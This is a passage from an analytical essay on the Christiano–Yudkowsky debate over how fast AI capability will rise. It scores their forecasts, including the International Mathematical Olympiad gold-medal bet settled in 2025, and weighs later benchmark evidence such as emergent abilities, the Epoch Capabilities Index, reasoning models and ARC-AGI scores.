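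Yudkowsky also proposed that Christiano write up "Paul's View of the Next Five Years" without waiting for an opponent. If Christiano thought the future was more predictable than Yudkowsky did, he could predict narrow outcomes and earn credit when they happened. Yudkowsky compared this to macroeconomics, where he thought he could write down predictions that were obvious to him but surprising to most of his readers, and get credit later even if nobody had disagreed.

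This would test Christiano against forecasters in general. If he gave 60% to a range of outcomes that most people gave 30%, and the result fell inside it, he would have done twice as well as they did. But it wouldn't show whether he had done better than Yudkowsky, who might also have given it 60%.

Christiano therefore wanted both men to give a probability for each event. He imagined Yudkowsky giving some surprising development a 20% chance while he gave it 5%. They would collect five such events, and if none happened, Christiano would get a point. He would have given each non-event a 95% chance and Yudkowsky 80%, so each one would multiply the odds in Christiano's favor by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. All five would multiply them by (0.95/0.80)<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.4, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should then favor Christiano by 2.4 to 1.

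If one of the five surprises happened, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. But five events are a weak test. Even if each has exactly a 20% chance and they are independent, there is a 33% chance that none happens. It would take eighteen events in a row without a surprise to reach 20 to 1 in Christiano's favour.

The calculation depends on Yudkowsky actually saying 20%. Christiano asked what he would learn if he published his own forecasts and 2 out of 20 possible surprises happened. The answer depends on Yudkowsky's probability, which Yudkowsky had not given. The table shows how the answer changes with that probability when Christiano's stays at 5%.

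| Yudkowsky's chance for each surprise | No surprises in 5 | 2 surprises in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 to 1 for Christiano | 1.4 to 1 for Christiano |
| 10% | 1.3 to 1 for Christiano | 1.5 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| 5% | No change | No change |

The same two surprises can count as evidence for either man. If Yudkowsky gives no probability in advance, his supporters can credit him with 10% after a surprising year and 5% after a quiet one. Christiano made a similar complaint about isolated surprises. He said Yudkowsky would gain little by citing an event to which Christiano would have given 10%, unless Yudkowsky explained how he gave it more without giving less to the boring outcomes that made up the other 90%.

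Yudkowsky may still have had an honest reason to hesitate. In MIRI's closing discussion thread, Christiano said he answered questions with probability distributions while Yudkowsky was "bailing with 'the future is hard to predict'". Ngo pointed out in the same thread that someone who knows more than other people and someone who is overconfident see those people in much the same way, and suggested that this was happening when the two men tried to forecast machine learning. But someone who thinks the future is hard to predict can still give wide ranges and middling probabilities, and those are enough for Christiano's method.

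EfficientZero, the Atari program, gave Christiano and Yudkowsky a small example of how the scoring could work. In their logged discussion on 26 November, Christiano listed three ways it had turned out to be ordinary. The gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had published similar results soon afterwards, and DeepMind didn't seem to have cared much about this benchmark. Christiano argued that he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of the three had been true, so he should get some credit when all three were. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and gave him "a Bayes point".

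Yudkowsky added that they had to judge such evidence over many events. Even if progress was jerky, he said, Christiano would still win small amounts of credit in most weeks, and he would win back more once every year or two. With the 20% and 5% figures, one surprise cancels about eight quiet outcomes, so Christiano comes out ahead if fewer than about one in nine of the chosen surprises happen.

On 19 October, Yudkowsky had already posted a link to a tweet that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". The tweet probably showed the graph of mostly gradual AI records that he mentioned two weeks later. That seems about the right weight to give a few more smooth trends, since his own view also allowed for most of them.

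A long record of correctly expecting nothing unusual is also poor evidence of whether a forecaster would see an exception coming. Yudkowsky complained of AI sceptics who keep saying that some achievement won't happen in the next five or ten years. Because it can only happen once, they are right for a long time, but they keep saying so until perhaps two years before it happens. He didn't count Christiano among them.

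### Working backwards from the end

Since they had failed to find a bet by working forwards, Yudkowsky suggested in September that they start from their different pictures of the final days and work back to earlier signs. He offered some that would favour Christiano's view. One was companies spending more than $50 billion on a single model, which would favour it slightly, while spending $10 trillion would favour it much more. Another was ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. All of these were possible under Yudkowsky's own theory, but more likely under Christiano's.

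Yudkowsky pointed out that these were only ways for Christiano to win, and thought Christiano should now name some signs that would favor Yudkowsky's view. He had earlier asked what shouldn't happen before world output doubled over four years, and recalled Christiano answering that nothing should double it in one year. Yudkowsky thought that answer followed too directly from Christiano's premises to be useful.

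Christiano gave better answers this time. He said he would worry if AI could run a factory that automatically builds other factories but hardly anyone used it, or if AI could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it was still small. He would also count it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view if making models larger stopped working and a clever idea then made "crazy stuff happen".

They also considered a machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a test. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove it well before the economy took off, because a spectacular proof needn't depend on commercial progress. Christiano gave one chance in three that a machine would prove it before world output was growing steadily at 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure might be above 90%. But Yudkowsky was confident mainly that the growth wouldn't come first. He put the chance of a proof before the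 end of the world at perhaps 65% if AGI was a long way off, and 40% if it was only about five years away. The next day Christiano said that an early proof wouldn't surprise him much either, so it would no longer help decide between their views.

Christiano then predicted that no measure people were already tracking would jump. He expected Yudkowsky to point instead to some new application that nobody had thought of measuring, and he expected to reply that it wasn't very valuable. They had already had much the same argument about Go.

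### A bet that pays at the end of the world

The two forecasts differed most clearly on economic growth. On the first night, Christiano had suggested that they bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before doom, but he immediately saw the problem with the bet and told Yudkowsky, "you don't get to win until doom".

Christiano later made the offer more precise, giving a 25% chance to four consecutive years of real economic growth above 10% before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting reasonable and agree that automation had caused the growth, rather than, for example, recovery from a pandemic. Four years of 10% growth would increase output by about 46%, so this condition is easier to meet than the doubling in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff.

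Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to fit in. Christiano gave the example of growth of 50% in one year after less than 10% the year before. But on Yudkowsky's own forecast, such a year would probably never happen. Christiano admitted that the conditions were rather arbitrary and that waiting until just before the end was unsatisfying. A later deadline would raise his probability above 25% but make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

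Yudkowsky could also win by waiting. If growth in 2041 is 10% or less, there won't be enough time left for four fast years before 2045, but nobody will have the figures until 2042, more than twenty years after the debate. People would learn very little about AGI from such a win, because the catastrophe he feared would not have happened yet, and people who had never expected much from AI would have been right about growth too.

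Suppose Yudkowsky had given the four fast years a 5% chance, compared with Christiano's 25%. If they happened, the result would favour Christiano by 5 to 1. If they didn't, it would favour Yudkowsky by only about 1.3 to 1, because Christiano had given that outcome a 75% chance.

Betting money would solve part of the problem, because Christiano could pay Yudkowsky at the start and Yudkowsky could pay back a larger sum if the fast growth came. But Yudkowsky mainly wanted evidence that would persuade other people while there was still time to act on it, and Christiano couldn't give him that in advance.

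### Does a late theory have to be silent early on?

On 4 November, during a discussion of machine translation, Christiano asked why a new idea should have about a 50% chance of overtaking gradual progress in transformative AI but less than a 10% chance in translation. If the world is full of neglected ideas, some should produce surprises in ordinary fields too.

If Yudkowsky thinks AI in general is full of large undiscovered improvements, he should expect more surprises than Christiano in the next few years, and the two can test this by scoring batches of forecasts. If he thinks only the core of generality will arrive abruptly, there may be no early surprises to bet on. But then AlphaGo and GPT-3 give his theory little support, because past surprises can't be evidence for a theory that implies nothing about future ones.

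In practice he leaned towards the first answer. He told Christiano in September that he expected more improvements as large as the transformer's. That makes part of his theory testable long before AGI, but a test needed numbers and dates, which he was often reluctant to supply. Christiano, by contrast, repeatedly offered to bet on almost anything in AI.

The claim about the core itself is harder to test early, but it can be tested. A lasting halfway stage, which it rules out, would count against it, as would the spending and salaries that Yudkowsky listed. He could lose credit gradually for years, while the strongest evidence in his favour would come very late. Christiano's claim about crowded fields was also hard to test early. He didn't expect a single result to settle the matter, and thought that events usually weaken worldviews modestly without falsifying them.

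The two sides did eventually find one early test. In the comments under the first log, they gave different probabilities that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

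## Who won the bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad?

Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, which both men had thought unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for pre-university students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants normally win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), who announced Google DeepMind's IMO result that year. Yudkowsky and Christiano based their bet on the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing public challenge to build an AI that wins gold.

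### From 1% to 8%

The bet grew out of a comment Yudkowsky made in November 2021. He thought that theorem-proving programs had a lot of unused potential, which an idea like the network-guided search in AlphaGo might bring out. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised at all by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and an AI winning gold in 2024. Christiano said that a gold in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level".

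Yudkowsky wanted to know in advance whether Christiano would explain such a result away by saying that earlier models had been small and the field had spent little, so of course a much bigger model had won. Christiano answered that spending might well rise by a few orders of magnitude, and that he still didn't expect this to be enough. AI companies did go on to spend far more, but he had already allowed for that, so the extra spending doesn't excuse his forecast.

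After a little more thought, Christiano raised his estimate to about 2% for the next three years and to less than 4% by the end of 2025. Another commenter pointed out that Metaculus gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. "Ha! Okay then," Yudkowsky wrote, and said his own probability was at least 16%. He hadn't looked at any data on theorem-proving, and he admitted that the size of the gap between his estimate and Christiano's made him nervous.

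Christiano then went through the problems from the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive automated prover would do each year. He thought gold was unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and fairly easy to imagine in the other two. He had forgotten how often a contestant can win gold by solving only four of the six problems. Some problems that people find hard, especially in geometry, can also be solved by long mechanical calculation. He said he felt bad about his 4% and deserved to lose some points for it whatever happened.

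Christiano's final forecasts were an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem at any of them. The second was closer to his belief that machines would fail to solve the hardest problems, because a gold medal depended too much on whether a given year's problems happened to suit a computer. He defined the hardest problem as number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In those cases he used number 3.

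In February 2022, Christiano set out both men's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and invited Yudkowsky to raise his. A higher forecast would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if an AI won gold, and Christiano thought he would probably want to raise it. Yudkowsky did not change it, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem.

### What would count

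A reader opened a market on the bet at Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by*, Christiano later explained how he would judge the 2025 contest:

- The developers must have finished the system before 15 July 2025, and must not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It gets four and a half hours for each day's problems.
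- Only complete solutions count, with no partial credit.
- It can write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one. It can produce many candidates, but it has to choose a single proof to submit.
- A company can grade its own system's work, as long as its conclusion looks defensible.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had never quite agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% forecast was for systems built before the 2025 contest. Christiano said he would have raised it to about 10% if companies had until December to attempt the 2025 problems. He also said that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

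In his comment, he said he had been worried about a fairly traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year when 28 points were enough. He had thought it very unlikely that a large language model would solve hard combinatorics problems that each need a fresh idea. On 12 July, three days before the contest, Manifold's traders put the chance of a gold at 45%.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

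DeepMind came within a point of gold in 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and it learns by a method adapted from AlphaZero. This approach is close to the missing idea that Yudkowsky had guessed at.

Forum readers discussed caveats to the result in *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International*. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Christiano's terms allowed the translation but not the extra time, so one more point would not have settled the bet.

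AlphaProof also solved problem 6 that year, which only five human contestants solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, and AlphaProof failed on it. Christiano had written the rule to screen out problems that are easier for machines than for people, and it worked as he intended.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that their systems had scored 35, the minimum for gold. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both systems had solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Both were language models rather than specialised provers, and they read the problems and wrote their proofs in English.

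The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, and the Olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had not arranged official grading. It asked three former medallists to mark each proof and accepted a score only when they all agreed, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). OpenAI also published its proofs, so outsiders could look for mistakes.

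The result surprised some of the people responsible for it. Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he had thought a gold in 2025 was "really unlikely".

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such scores with each other or with human ones. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Tao asked readers to imagine a team leader who gives the students several days, rewrites the questions for them, lets all six work together, submits only their best answer, or quietly withdraws if they do badly. Ordinary students could look like gold medallists under such rules.

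Most of these objections don't affect the bet. Christiano's terms ruled out extra time and helpful rewriting, but explicitly allowed a system to try many approaches at once and pick one. They also allowed any number of companies to try, and a single success was enough. The bet was therefore only about whether some AI could do this at least once. Tao's warning still applies fully to anyone who wants to know how often such a system succeeds or what each attempt costs.

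### Did Christiano concede?

Under Christiano's original post, one reader linked to OpenAI's announcement and wrote that it probably didn't meet the standards of the bet yet but was "pretty close". A later comment says that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". This is a second-hand report, not a formal concession in Christiano's own words, but it fits the market's rules, which required one of the two men to acknowledge the result before it could resolve to yes. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have formally claimed victory.

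Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and no AI had. In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so under the rule the hardest was problem 6, which both systems missed. But Christiano had given separate probabilities for the gold medal and the hardest problem, and by his own terms he lost on the gold medal. The result on the hardest problem was consistent with his 4% forecast, but it did not give him a win over Yudkowsky, who had made no forecast for it.

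### One bit

Christiano had agreed to score the bet in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between his and Yudkowsky's probabilities for what happened. Because an AI won gold, Yudkowsky received log<sub>2</sub>(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have received log<sub>2</sub>(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits.

If each forecast fully represented its author's theory, one bit of evidence would move a reader from even odds to 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky. Christiano at first recommended that update. After a commenter objected that 1.05 to 1 would be more sensible, he moved the advice to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question carefully.

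The bet was also unlikely to provide much evidence. If the true chance of a gold was 16%, Yudkowsky's average gain would be 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano's average gain would be about 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky gained a full bit because the unlikely outcome, a gold, occurred.

Yudkowsky's score also looks less impressive beside some of the other forecasts people made at the time.

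| Forecast of a gold by 2025 | Probability | Score compared with Yudkowsky's 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, before looking at past problems | Under 4% | At least 2 bits worse |
| Christiano's final forecast | 8% | 1 bit worse |
| Metaculus, November 2021 | About 8% | 1 bit worse |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | 0.9 bits better |
| Manifold, soon after the market opened | 40% | 1.3 bits better |

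The Manifold price is a shaky comparison because the market was new and a single trader had just pushed it down from 58%. The Metaculus forecast was for the official challenge, which also required the developers to release their system publicly. Still, Yudkowsky beat Christiano by giving a higher probability to an AI winning gold, and some people with no theory of general intelligence gave better forecasts than either of them.

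### What Christiano had promised to change

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his mind. He might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He would also take a gold as a sign that his error bars were too narrow.

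Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by 2.3, so Christiano was in effect saying that an early gold was 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. To be consistent, he also had to lower his probability of a hard takeoff slightly if no gold came. Given an 8% chance that it would rise to 50%, it had to average about 28% in the other 92% of cases to match his starting figure of 30%.

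However, he had written that he would move in the same direction but somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. By his own rule, the result should have left him somewhere between 30% and 50% on hard takeoff, but he hadn't given an exact figure.

The same post lists things the bet would not test, and these limits are hard to reconcile with such a large update. Christiano described the bet as a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, little money had gone into theorem-proving, and its economic importance was low, so the result wouldn't bear much on his claims about crowded fields or early investment. He also thought it would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. He thought it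 could show that progress depended more on where people put their engineering effort than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling".

The events of 2025 only partly support that reading. OpenAI credited new techniques for training models on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and letting the model think for hours. Those are engineering choices that somebody had to make. But both companies started from the same kind of general models that everybody had been scaling up for years, and they reached the same score within days of each other.

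### Five easy problems and a brutal one

If a core of generality exists, it should be visible on problems that need a new idea. The 2025 contest was a poor place to look for it, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues based on its problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of each Olympiad problem, and he rated the 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. The contest had one hard problem instead of the usual two, and that problem was one of only three since 2000 that Chen had rated so high.

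AI had already solved problems rated above 25. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024. In May 2025 Google reported that a version of Deep Think, the system that later won gold, had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when given four tries. So the systems could solve anything up to medium difficulty but not a "brutal" problem, and the contest had no problems in between that could have shown where their limit was.

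The proofs don't seem to show a new kind of insight. Problem 1 is about sets of lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can see that one of the lines must run along a side of any large triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence. Both language models reached the same step through paragraphs of algebra, presumably because they couldn't picture the triangle. Problem 3 mostly required trying the obvious substitutions, which the models did.

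Problem 6 was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one bare square in every row and column. The answer is 2,112, though the natural first guess is 4,048. No language model found the right answer. Christiano had thought a language model would be very unlikely to solve this kind of combinatorics problem, so his view of what is hard for these systems was more accurate than his odds.

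Epoch AI had published much of its argument for discounting the medal before the competition, so it was not simply explaining away an inconvenient result. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* distinguished results that might cause hype from results that would tell us something new. Forum readers quoted its forecast of a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold, nearly all of it from the scenario in which the exam had few hard combinatorics problems and AlphaProof could grind through the rest. Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a qualitatively creative proof, but two language models solved problem 3. Although that problem was unusually easy for its position, the forecast was still wrong about which kind of system would win.

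Epoch AI thinks the real advance was in reliability. The models wrote five long proofs without logical gaps, with only one submission per problem and no automatic checker. Before then, language models had often produced arguments that looked like proofs but turned out to be invalid when checked.

The argument on the forum was mainly about how far that reliability extends beyond mathematics. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose methods and no technique specific to the Olympiad. One commenter replied that a proof can always be checked in principle by translating it into a formal language, so training might have exploited a feature of mathematics that most work lacks. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. Neither company published enough detail to settle the question.

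Even so, it matters that two companies succeeded with general language models related to the chatbots they were already selling. A specialised system could also do it, since the AI company Harmonic solved the same five problems with one that writes formal proofs. The success of the general models fits Christiano's claim that the methods behind AI products are "all the same stuff". It is also what we would expect if, as Ngo suggested, there is a continuous spectrum from memorizing patterns to general intelligence. It is weak evidence at most for Yudkowsky's core. He can say that five of the problems needed little depth and the sixth needed a lot, which fits Epoch AI's description of them, but nobody used that distinction to predict the score.

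The larger problem is that the bet was about a date, so Yudkowsky would win whether AI mathematics jumped from nothing to gold or improved smoothly but faster than Christiano expected. What happened looks more like smooth improvement. Yudkowsky had sketched a scenario in which shocking headlines were followed a year later by a gold. This was about right, but a year late, and people had a year's notice from those headlines.

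In 2021 Christiano had offered a side bet that would have tested whether AI progress was gradual or sudden. He thought that if an AI won gold, there was only about a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky might give a higher probability to AI jumping straight past the human level. Yudkowsky gave no number. The first two AIs to win gold each solved five problems. Companies claimed perfect scores at the 2026 contest, too late to affect either of Christiano's forecasts. If outside grading confirms those scores, the best AI result rose from four problems to five to six in three successive years.

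## Has general capability since 2021 risen smoothly or in steps?

Christiano expected machines to improve gradually at mathematics and many other tasks. In September 2021 he told Yudkowsky that AI would probably "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". A week later, in a logged discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, he said he didn't think GPT-3 was missing a core of generality. He thought it didn't really understand what was going on, but he expected later models to overcome this and "gracefully glide up" to human level. Yudkowsky also expected later models to overcome it, but only after a big architectural innovation.

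### What clicked for GPT-3?

Yudkowsky thought progress had already been less smooth than Christiano supposed. In his notes on "Takeoff Speeds", he pointed to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click". He later asked Christiano how to measure that step, and whether the measure would capture the change that people felt. Christiano wanted to discuss a particular application instead. He added that OpenAI had spent about 100 times as much on GPT-3 as on GPT-2, and that GPT-3 was "still really dumb".

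In the comments on the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, readers tried to measure how smoothly capability had risen. Matthew Barnett posted a graph of scores on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a program predicts the next word of a text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two. Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with Penn Treebank. People could teach it a new task by showing it a few examples, and he asked who in 2018 had predicted that a model of roughly that size would be able to do this. Barnett could name nobody, but said that people rarely publish forecasts that specific.

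Arithmetic shows how both views could be right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that the version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right and the full version, with 175 billion, got 80%. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, suggested that such an ability may improve continuously with size, but that companies increase size in large steps, and one step can take a model halfway up the curve. In that case, OpenAI would have seen gradual improvement if it had trained a few models between those sizes. Christiano had similarly expected Codex's usefulness to rise in steps set by arbitrary decisions about when to release a new version.

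### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating the small models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper listed dozens of tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring usually creates the jump. Most of the tasks gave no credit for partly correct answers. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, the scores rose smoothly with model size.

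Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, and that one mistake spoils the answer.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The score hardly moves as the skill improves from 50% to 70%, but a slightly smaller improvement, from 80% to 99%, raises the score from 11% to 90%.

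The choice of tasks can also make a curve look sharper. In the 2021 comments, one reader reported early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 language tasks written by many contributors. Average scores had risen slowly up to about 10 billion parameters and much faster after that. Another reader pointed out that contributors might have favoured tasks that small models couldn't do and large ones were just learning. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022), which published the full results, reported that performance tended to improve gradually on tasks that relied on knowledge, and that sudden improvements were common on tasks with several steps or brittle scoring.

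Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the models predicted text well enough, then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that giving small models extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier. The researchers used this effect to predict some of these thresholds for models without the extra training. In the best cases, the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

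The 2023 reply is a good argument against treating a sharp curve as proof of a sudden change inside the model. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's argument, which allows for smooth progress with sudden consequences. A company has little use for an accounting program that gets one in every ten steps wrong, so for many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters.

### A step of about a year, then a steeper slope

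Single tests are very sensitive to how they are scored, so researchers have tried combining many of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built from nearly 40 benchmarks. The index assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the known scores. A model rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The index can therefore compare two models that have never taken the same test. Its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

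The best candidate for a break in this record is September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers train it by rewarding successful attempts. According to Epoch AI, o1-mini scored 136.6, which was 6.6 points above the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released twelve weeks before. The earlier rate of progress determines how far ahead of schedule this gain came.

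| Earlier rate | Points a year | Progress in the step | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| Epoch's trend for models without reasoning | 6 | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 8 | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

The top row probably exaggerates the jump, because it covers only 15 months, during which the record hardly moved. A reasonable estimate is therefore somewhat under a year of progress, compared with about ten years for AlphaGo Zero and four to eight for AlphaFold 2. This estimate is uncertain, because o1-mini's true score could plausibly be as low as 133. GPT-4.5, a model of the older kind that does not reason in this way, also caught up quickly, scoring 137.6 in February 2025, less than six months after o1-mini.

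By then the best reasoning models were well ahead, because they were improving faster. Epoch AI found that the record rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Over two years, that difference adds up to 16 points, more than twice the original step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration earlier, to April 2024, and estimates that the best score grew 90% faster afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the increase as from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

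April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model was released, so either reasoning was not the only cause or the date is slightly wrong. The method assumes progress changed pace at a single moment, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

The curve since then doesn't closely match either man's picture. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. For the three measures that showed an acceleration, two separate straight lines did better than curves that keep getting steeper, the kind of growth Christiano's essay had described. After o1-mini, no new record up to June 2026 came more than about two months ahead of the 14-point trend, so there were no more steps of that size. But there was no further acceleration either, even though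 AI companies were handing more of their research to AI. Perhaps that help was still too small to show, or it only made up for improvements getting harder to find.

### Was reasoning the big innovation?

Christiano and Yudkowsky had tried to agree in advance on what would count as a big change. In the log of Christiano and colleagues, Christiano proposed several possible changes to GPT-3's design and Yudkowsky rated how big each one was. One was "internal stochastic actions trained with reinforce". In this design, the network makes some random choices before answering and is trained to favor the choices that work. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he was imagining it correctly, but said it sounded large. Reasoning models do something very similar, except that the choices are written words.

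By that rating, the large innovation Yudkowsky expected arrived. But what happened also fits Christiano's claim that more layers and perhaps a different training objective would be enough, because reasoning models are still transformers and the main change was in how developers train them.

Christiano noticed at the time that by Yudkowsky's ratings the field was already making more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky replied that a big change more often brings a minor improvement than a big one. Christiano therefore suggested looking at whether changes merely keep models on the old trend, cut the computation needed by a factor of 10 or 100, or produce models that improve much faster as they grow. He thought this question was the most fundamental.

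The index suggests faster improvement, since its slope changed more than its level. This evidence is inconclusive because the index plots ability against time, and companies were also spending more each year. Still, a method that roughly doubles the pace of progress has a larger effect than the routine tweaks Christiano described. Its first version was less than a year ahead, which is a smaller gain than Yudkowsky's idea of a missing ingredient would imply.

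### Puzzles and games nobody had seen

Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen far more abruptly than the index. The ARC-AGI tests are the most relevant, because their designers wanted to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the original version, the solver sees a few small coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

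For years, larger language models scored barely higher on ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who designed the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. At the earlier rate of 5 points in four years, that gain of about 71 points would have taken more than 50 years.

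That figure mainly shows that percentages are a poor measure near zero. But the episode is also the best evidence for Yudkowsky in this part of the record. On this one test, larger models had brought little progress and then a clever idea brought a lot, which is roughly the pattern Christiano had said would favour Yudkowsky's view. An early model that used the idea, o1-preview, was only about as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet when ARC Prize, which runs the tests, tried it in September 2024. The jump came from three more months of work on the new method and from letting the model do a lot of computation on each puzzle.

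ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best AI score at release was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard setup, which it uses to compare models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9%, a 37-point difference due to the software around the model, with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can take into account at one time.

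The rise looks much steadier when measured in odds, which is close to how the Epoch index treats a benchmark. At 0.5%, the odds of success are about 1 to 199. They grew 86-fold in the four months to July and almost fourfold in the next six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, but they show that the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% need not have involved a sudden break.

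The index shows no comparable jump elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 came out 24 weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 6.6 points higher, which is almost exactly the usual rate of 14 points a year. Over the same 24 weeks, Anthropic's models went from failing nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 to scoring 30%.

In 2021, Cotra had suggested something similar as a sign in Yudkowsky's favour. She imagined a small model that had learned how to learn video games and could then pick up a new one in a couple of hours of play. The models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 fit her example only loosely, because they were among the most capable in the world and came five years later.

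### How long a task can AI finish?

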